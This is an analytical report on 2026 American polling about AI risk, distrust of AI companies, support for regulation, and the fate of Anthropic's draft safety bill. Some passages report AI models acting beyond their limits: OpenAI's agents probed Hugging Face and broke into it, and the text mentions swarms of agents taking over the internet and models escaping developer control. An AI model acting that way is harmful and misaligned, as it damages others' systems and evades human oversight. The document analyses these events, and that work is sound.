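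CBS News asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Someone who thinks companies promote AI to gain power might see a warning as an admission, since telling people that a product could kill them is unlikely to increase its use. Or they might see it as another bid for power by companies that claim only they can control what they have built. The poll cannot show which interpretation is more common.

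Verasight's June 2026 survey came closer to the question by asking about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 43 percent thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9 percent mainly to protect the public. Another 15 percent saw the two motives as equal, and 33 percent did not know enough to say. Among people who had an opinion, nearly two-thirds chose the companies' benefit.

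In the same survey, 89 percent of all adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 11 percent opposed it. Even if every opponent also believed that industry proposals mainly benefit the companies, 32 percent of all adults would still hold that belief and support independent review. Therefore, at least seven in ten of the people who held that belief supported independent review.

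So distrust of the companies does not stop people from wanting them regulated. But Verasight asked about independent review without attributing it to anyone. Support might have been lower if the question had said that Anthropic was in favour, which matters in practice because Amodei's September plan calls for outside evaluators. A pollster could easily test this by naming Anthropic to a random half of the respondents, as Verasight did with Sanders in the same survey.

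Suspicion of motives also seems to have had little to do with why people rejected the original warning. In a 2023 survey, 31 percent of respondents disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and researchers sorted their written explanations by theme. The most common, at 36 percent, was that other problems were more important. About 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent said it was not a threat yet. Fewer thought people would keep AI under control or pointed to its benefits. No theme covered distrust of the people who signed the statement.

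That is limited evidence, because the statement is one sentence and does not mention its signatories, so respondents would have had to know about them already. People also cannot always say why they disagree with something, and in 2023 nobody was weighing the warning against a coming share sale. The answers do show that the statement's wording gave some people a reason to object that had nothing to do with its source. It ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents disputed the ranking or thought of climate change instead. Among younger people, 43 percent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people.

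Distrust of AI companies may go along with more support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found, in American survey data from 2023, that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it. The researchers suggest that these people see less need for anyone else to step in. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation. Perceived risk and trust were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it.

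If that relationship is causal, an executive whose warning seems manipulative could raise support for regulation by being disliked, which a group like Fight for the Future might welcome. But the relationship may not be causal. People who believe in free markets tend to trust companies and dislike regulation, and making them distrust Altman would not necessarily change their view of government.

Trust in government is also low. In the May poll by CBS News, 67 percent of adults, including 80 percent of Democrats, thought that US government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI was used appropriately. Even so, about half of each party told Verasight that the government should have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and only 16 percent of all adults chose the companies. When Verasight asked about the actual dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic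 over one of the company's models, 30 percent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe and 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, but 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

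## Public opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

CBS News and Verasight asked about the companies' motives in May and June, months before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. Within a week of Coxon's post, the warnings dominated the news, and four polls soon followed. September was therefore a kind of natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because there was no control group of Americans who hadn't been exposed to the warnings.

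### What the pollsters found

The first poll was Politico's, for which the London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The margin of error was 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it significant and 26 percent moderate. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The interviews overlapped with President Trump's "hoax" posts, yet 60 percent of his 2024 voters saw at least that much risk, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters.

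In its poll for Politico, Public First also asked respondents why they thought executives give the warnings, which CBS News had not asked in its May poll. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 percent thought they say it to make their products look powerful.

Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to a CBS News poll published on 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

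Quinnipiac University asked the fullest set of questions, surveying 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September with a margin of error of 3.5 points. All but one of the results in the table come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. The result on safety and innovation comes from International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

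| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Making AI companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Whether the United States should establish guardrails for AI | 74% very important, 17% somewhat important |
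| Safety or staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% safety, 14% innovation |
| What US companies should do about the pace of AI | 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down |
| The greater concern | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% AI agents doing harm on their own |

Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival (first row). But when people had to choose, more of them feared what other people would do with AI than what AI would do by itself (last row). Amodei's essay was mainly about the danger from AI itself.

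AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64 percent of them thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

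The share of people who say they want AI development to stop seems to depend on the options a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development. In its poll, 48 percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue for the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and only 30 percent chose stopping. Many people who would choose a pause over continued development probably prefer a slowdown to either. A group that wants a moratorium can therefore accurately cite Politico's poll, and a company that wants "pacing" can cite Quinnipiac's.

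### Distrust and support for regulation in the same people

As in Verasight's June survey, distrust and support for regulation overlap heavily in the Quinnipiac poll, where 74 percent of adults distrust the leaders of AI companies and 14 percent do not support independent safety standards. Even if everyone in that 14 percent distrusts the leaders, the other 60 percent who distrust them support the standards. So at least eight in ten people who distrust the leaders want the standards.

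By the same arithmetic, at least 47 percent of adults both worried about human survival and distrusted the people who had just warned them about it. Evan Greer's position, that the danger is real and the executives are not to be trusted, is therefore common, whether or not executives' statements led people to it.

The race with China does not seem to cancel support for regulation either. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69 percent of adults in the same poll agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. At least 55 percent must therefore have wanted both to stay ahead and to impose standards that might slow American companies down. The article noted that the poll left unclear how people would rank the two. Voters who want both have not yet had to choose between them, and opponents of a real bill would try to force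 that choice.

The firmest conclusion from September's polls is that the public deeply distrusts the companies and supports regulation by large majorities. Support for regulation did not collapse after the warnings and the president's attack on them, but it may have fallen by a few points. A drop that small can't be ruled out because most earlier polls worded their questions about regulation differently.

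Public support for regulating AI was already high before September. In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, but its figures are close to those of pollsters with no stake in the answer. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 percent favoured strict regulation and 25 percent minimal regulation in August 2026.

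The questions behind Rutgers' 59 percent in August and Quinnipiac's 86 percent in September differ too much for the two figures to be compared. Rutgers gave people an attractive alternative, light regulation to promote innovation. Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback, slower development, but otherwise simply asked people to support or oppose a reasonable-sounding rule.

### Questions that the same pollster repeated

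Quinnipiac asked the same question about AI in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026, so its results can be compared over time. It asked whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent in September. The share expecting more good was 34 percent in both March and September 2026.

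Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the March survey had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. The fall of 2 points between March and September is well within the two polls' combined margin of just under 5 points. The true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so the warnings are very unlikely to have coincided with a large jump in the share of people who expect harm.

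That is more informative about the general mood than about the warnings, because the question is about day-to-day life and Amodei wrote about what a swarm of AI agents might do within a year. Someone who found him completely convincing could still answer that a chatbot helps with the shopping and the homework. Two days after Coxon's post, Axios observed that many people find AI unimpressive in daily use but are terrified of where it is heading. A question about daily life could miss a large rise in that fear.

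Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community did rise, from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But this question is even less related to the warnings. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

The 7-point difference between the March and September polls doesn't show that concern fell after the loudest warnings yet, because the questions were different. The March question was about AI in general, and 38 percent were very concerned and 42 percent somewhat concerned, or 80 percent together. The September question was about a threat to human survival, and the total was 73 percent. People can worry about how AI will affect their children's schooling without thinking that it will kill anybody.

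Quinnipiac's older questions show better where opinion was heading before September. These results are from the trend file that Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March.

| Opinion | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 69% | 74% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
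| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% |

Opinion of AI worsened on all of these questions in under a year. The question on government regulation comes closest to measuring policy support, and its result rose by only 5 points, partly because it started so high. The question on interests comes closest to measuring trust in the companies. The share who said they didn't know enough to answer it fell from 54 to 46 percent, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5 percent. So people who made up their minds about the industry during that time seem mostly to have decided against it.

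Any effect of the September warnings would have come on top of this drift. If a pollster asked the regulation question again and found 77 percent, that could simply be the old trend continuing at half a point a month. A figure of 85 percent would be harder to explain without a new cause, though it wouldn't identify that cause.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, published before the warnings, points in the same direction. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). This ended two years of slow improvement but left trust slightly above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the fall was much steeper, from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Republicans remained the most trusting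 political group, at 35 percent, down from 41 percent a year earlier.

Gallup asks about any business that uses AI, including a bank or a supermarket, while Quinnipiac asks about the leaders of AI companies, so Gallup's 27 percent and Quinnipiac's 24 percent can't be compared to show a trend. Gallup's series does show that trust was already falling when Coxon resigned, so anyone who blames the September warnings for low trust has to explain the earlier decline. Executives had also issued warnings in 2025 and early 2026, and the series can't show whether those contributed.

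Gallup also asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share saying it does rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, back to about its 2023 level. Quinnipiac found 55 percent in March. Most of that 16-point difference is probably because Gallup offers a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

### Why 71 percent in May and 64 percent in September are not a trend

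In mid-May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure at the end of September, published in October, was 64 percent. The two figures come from different pollsters, but someone who wanted to show that the warnings had backfired could present them as a 7-point fall.

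The first problem is that YouGov's own figure did not stay at 71 percent. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found 65 percent. Since the figure moved 6 points in about three weeks, long before Coxon's post, a 7-point difference between two pollsters over more than four months means very little. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent.

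The pollsters also recorded different numbers of people without an opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives AP-NORC's full results. The last column below shows each figure recalculated using only the people who gave an opinion on the pace of AI development.

| Pollster and dates | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
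|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The headline figures are almost identical and the recalculated ones show a fall of about 10 points, but neither version is right. When people who are unsure have to pick an answer, many choose the middle one, which would raise AP-NORC's "about right" figure and lower the last column even if nobody had changed their mind. The safest reading is that roughly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in both February and September.

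The gap between the parties is harder to dismiss. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures were 76 percent and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points rather than 5. Unsure Republicans choosing "about right" instead of "not sure" would not explain the wider gap, because the 66 percent would stay the same. The change is consistent with Republicans taking a cue from Trump's posts. But pollsters differ in how they recruit respondents and count party supporters, so the comparison is only suggestive. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. If Republicans did follow the president, they seem to have followed him on speed, where his position was clearest.

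Questions about extinction are even harder to compare. In the summer, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In an earlier poll that Android Central described, 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Both polls came before September. Afterwards, 63 percent in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, and 73 percent in a Quinnipiac poll were concerned. The apparent rise in concern about extinction ranges from 10 to 46 points, depending on which polls are compared. The questions aren't equivalent, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could reasonably say that it isn't likely but still see a moderate risk and be concerned.

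### Other things that could have moved opinion

Any change that did take place between the spring and late September has at least four other possible causes.

The event hardest to separate from the warnings is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, because it influenced the warnings as well as the public. Amodei cited attacks of this kind as a reason to slow down. An event that both frightens voters and leads executives to speak will make it look as though the executives frightened the voters, even if nobody listened to them. The story was still developing in September, and on the day Politico's poll came out, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. However, most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. If they learned of it from coverage of Amodei's essay,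 some of its effect should be attributed to the warning.

Fear for jobs had been growing for longer. Besides the rise in Quinnipiac's figures, Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In May, 65 percent told CBS News that AI would decrease the number of jobs. People do not keep this fear separate from the others when a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast, so a single answer can reflect several worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*. He said he had no way of controlling any of it.

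Data centres had turned many people against the industry before September. A mid-August Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters found that 75 percent opposed a data centre near their community, and that the share strongly in favour had fallen from 13 to 4 percent in a year (TechRadar, 2026). The increase that Quinnipiac measured between March and September may therefore have happened entirely before Coxon wrote his post. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) described research in which people living far from proposed sites opposed them as much as people living nearby, so local nuisance does not explain all of the opposition. Some of it may reflect a more general dislike of AI, which warnings of extinction could have increased.

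The fourth cause is the election campaign. By late September, candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI, according to Claims Journal, and data centres featured in several major races. Voters were hearing complaints about AI from candidates, on top of anything they heard from the companies. Trump's announcement on 29 September that AI companies had agreed to police themselves through voluntary measures could not have affected the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results, because both pollsters had finished interviewing by then.

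### How to separate the warnings from everything else

To measure a warning's effect on opinion, researchers could start by interviewing the same people before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came close to having the necessary baseline. In its first survey of 2026, from 17 February to 20 March, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). It put its core questions to another 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If an autumn survey used the same wording, researchers could compare it with these two and see whether opinion had changed faster than it was already changing.

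Speed alone would not identify the cause. For that, a researcher could compare people who had heard the warnings with people who had not, and measure how much each group had changed:

estimated effect = change among those who heard − change among those who did not

If support for a testing law rose from 80 to 86 percent among people who had heard the warnings, and from 70 to 73 percent among the rest, the estimated effect of the warnings would be 6 − 3, or 3 percentage points. This calculation removes the influence of higher electricity bills and campaign advertisements as long as they changed support equally in both groups. The assumption of equal influence is the weak point, because people who follow AI closely enough to know what Amodei wrote are also more likely to have read about Hugging Face.

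A comparison with other countries would solve some of these problems. British and Canadian readers saw the same warnings in September, but their countries had no midterm campaign and their politicians were not calling the danger a hoax. If concern rose as much there as in the United States, the campaign would be a poor explanation for the American rise. The break-in at Hugging Face was news everywhere, so the comparison could not rule it out as an alternative explanation to the warnings.

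Only random assignment rules out all four rival explanations. A researcher could show respondents short reminders of Amodei's warning, the break-in, forecasts of job losses and the local costs of data centres. A computer would randomly decide whether each person saw each reminder, producing 16 possible combinations, and every respondent's answers would help estimate the effects of all four reminders. With 3,200 people, about 1,600 would see each reminder, which is enough to detect a difference of 5 points fairly reliably. After September, though, many respondents would already know about the warning, so reminding them of it would change fewer minds than the original news did.

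To measure the effect of the news itself, researchers would have to recruit people before the next big warning and pay a randomly chosen half to follow the coverage for a week, while the other half followed something else. They could not know the date in advance, but the wait in 2026 would have been short, because Altman, Brockman and Amodei all published new proposals on 30 November, eleven weeks after the first round.

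## From public support to law

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the agreement made self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The day after the signing, Quinnipiac reported that 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Congress had not passed the binding rules that most of the public wanted.

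### Why a popular rule can fail

A legislator cares how many people will base their vote on an issue, as well as how many agree with it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and divide as Quinnipiac's respondents did, with 86 percent for the standards and 9 percent against. That makes 258,000 supporters and 27,000 opponents. If 1 percent of the supporters would choose a candidate based on this issue, that is 2,580 votes. If 10 percent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry, that is 2,700. The legislator would then lose more votes than they gained by siding with the 86 percent.

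Those shares are invented, and most polls on AI don't measure the real ones. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Someone can make that forecast about politics in general without planning to vote differently.

Opponents of regulation also have an easier task, because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can stop a law that the other 59 want. The rule also makes it harder for the industry's allies to pass laws. Before the midterms, the Institute for Law & AI said Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a ban on state AI laws by the normal route, and it expected the attempt to fail.

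People who want regulation also disagree about who should do it. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws with national ones, might soon return in another form. Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress will replace those laws with weaker ones. According to Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also constrain regulation. Two groups that both want a federal law can therefore block each other's version.

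### What people want the rules to do

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people would give up to get the AI rules they want, which a poll about a single rule can't show. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals, a method called a conjoint experiment. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and war.

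Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large.

These gaps understate how strongly people prefer one proposal when the two differ on a feature. If each feature varies at random, half of all pairs match on safety and add nothing to the gap. On that assumption, a proposal that puts safety first wins about 62 percent of the time against one that doesn't, while a proposal that gives authority to government wins only about 53 percent of the time against one that gives it to companies. People across the seven countries want safe AI much more clearly than they want a government to supervise it.

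Americans also preferred safety to innovation and government to companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in Britain and Germany favoured international rules, so it is harder to win public support in the United States than in those countries for OpenAI's idea of an international body that could slow AI development.

People who saw AI as riskier supported regulation more and had a stronger preference for safety. This fits the view that warnings build support by raising perceived risk, though cautious people may simply both worry more and want more rules. Trust in technology companies was not significantly related to support for regulation, whereas in the American data of 2023, people who trusted AI companies were less likely to want them regulated. None of the proposals was about existential risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would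 make the same choices about the most powerful models.

RAND, an American research organisation, asked more directly whom people would trust. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of having someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48 percent rated it 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer.

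Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion. It could also express distrust, since people who trusted neither the government nor the companies had no better option. Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. This is surprising because 72 percent of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10.

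The researchers then looked at how the two answers were related, adjusting for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Each extra point in people's rating of the importance of monitoring was associated with 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". The odds were 12 percent higher for the US government and 9 percent lower for private companies. So people who rated monitoring as more important were less inclined to leave AI to the companies. However, the question was about who should run the systems, and someone could want OpenAI to run its own models and a federal agency to inspect them.

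The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It made people choose between policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
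| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Many people preferred it to no rules but switched to standards when they had that option, so a campaigner who cites the 63 percent as support for a ban leaves out a more popular alternative.

The institute's wording probably raised support for its preferred option. It described the standards as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. When the institute simply asked about federal national-security testing, support was lower, but 59 percent still favored it and 23 percent opposed it.

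The institute is less convincing on preemption. It calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law. The institute combines the last two groups to say that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But combining the 50 percent with the 16 percent shows that about two-thirds may accept federal law replacing state law at some point, though they disagree about whether Congress has to act first.

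### How the companies have treated actual bills

Regulatory capture, if it is happening, should be visible in how companies respond to bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman signed the extinction statement, and said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After the bill's author made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not formally endorse the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

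The next bill, SB 53, required less. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and had to change little to comply, because it already published a safety plan. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they followed certain federal or European commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar, and both companies welcomed it while calling for a federal law.

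Anthropic and OpenAI had both warned of extinction, and the laws they accepted mostly required them to disclose what they were doing. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledged that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal was much more detailed about preemption than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models, leaving policymakers to work out most of those. This is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, though a preemption clause is also much easier to write than a test for dangerous AI.

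Companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future opposes state AI laws and chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI welcomed that law, though its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

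On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who argued in September that the warnings made regulation harder to postpone, helps lead the group. This tie is relevant when judging his argument, as an executive's tie to a company would be.

Companies are funding opposite sides, so the industry cannot be capturing regulation as a single body. Anthropic's donation is consistent with its warnings. Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with the limits on superintelligence he proposed in November 2026, unless the summer's incidents changed his mind.

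### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

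The draft would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the danger met three conditions, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

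The swarm that Amodei imagined would easily pass the $1 billion threshold. The Hugging Face break-in helped convince him that companies must slow down, but it would fall short of the threshold, since he wrote that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Under the draft, the government could have blocked the models responsible only by convincing a judge that they were about to cause far worse harm.

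Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out the main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
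- The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not also require it to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.
- SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law would no longer apply. The FRONTIER Act would also override these laws, but Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
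- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so strengthening the rules would take another act of Congress.

Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court to block a model. Hashim did think parts of it were better than the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

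Anthropic first replied that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Cimino gave a longer answer, saying that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language and that Amodei's September ideas about pacing were too new to include. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this answer at length.

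Cimino's largest concession was on preemption. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. He said that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to leave states a larger role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He defended requiring a court to approve any block, because officials could abuse such a power, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

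Cimino compared blocking a model to emergency action against workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison, arguing that people can weigh the costs and benefits of ordinary hazards, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model before arguing about it in court.

Capture theory predicts weak rules that leave the companies in control of the tests, and the draft fits that prediction better than anything else in Anthropic's record. But Hashim thought the Trump administration's hostility had made the company anxious to protect itself, and Mowshowitz noted that the government had already stopped one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, without a proper procedure. That fear could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. It explains less well why the draft let evaluators certify themselves, although a hostile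 administration could misuse licences too. The draft would also have placed duties on Anthropic that no federal law imposes now.

Six weeks later Amodei published his principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them, and they are much closer to what the advocates wanted:

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
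|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who register with Commerce | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| How the government blocks a model | By convincing a court that the danger is imminent | Through a set administrative process, if the risk is unacceptable |
| What it can block | A model's release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
| Pace of development | Pacing ideas left out | A limit on AI improving itself, and on the rate of progress across the industry |

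The criticism had some effect, since Cimino promised changes within days. But the new limits on pace build on what Amodei had already called for in September. His warnings also let critics ask why a company that thought a catastrophe might be possible within a year wanted the government to have so little power to prevent one.

In June, Amodei asked for government power to block dangerous models, but the legal text turned out much narrower. The November principles are not yet a bill, and they could be narrowed in the same way. Others think the principles are too weak even as written. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called them a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an early pause followed by an attempt at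 an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### What followed the September warnings

The White House agreement of 29 September was the first national response. It called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentioned future "laws or regulations" without specifying any. Basu reported that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's reaction matches the fear of the warnings' critics that alarm would end in voluntary promises. Amodei, at least, did not treat the promises as a substitute for law, writing in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

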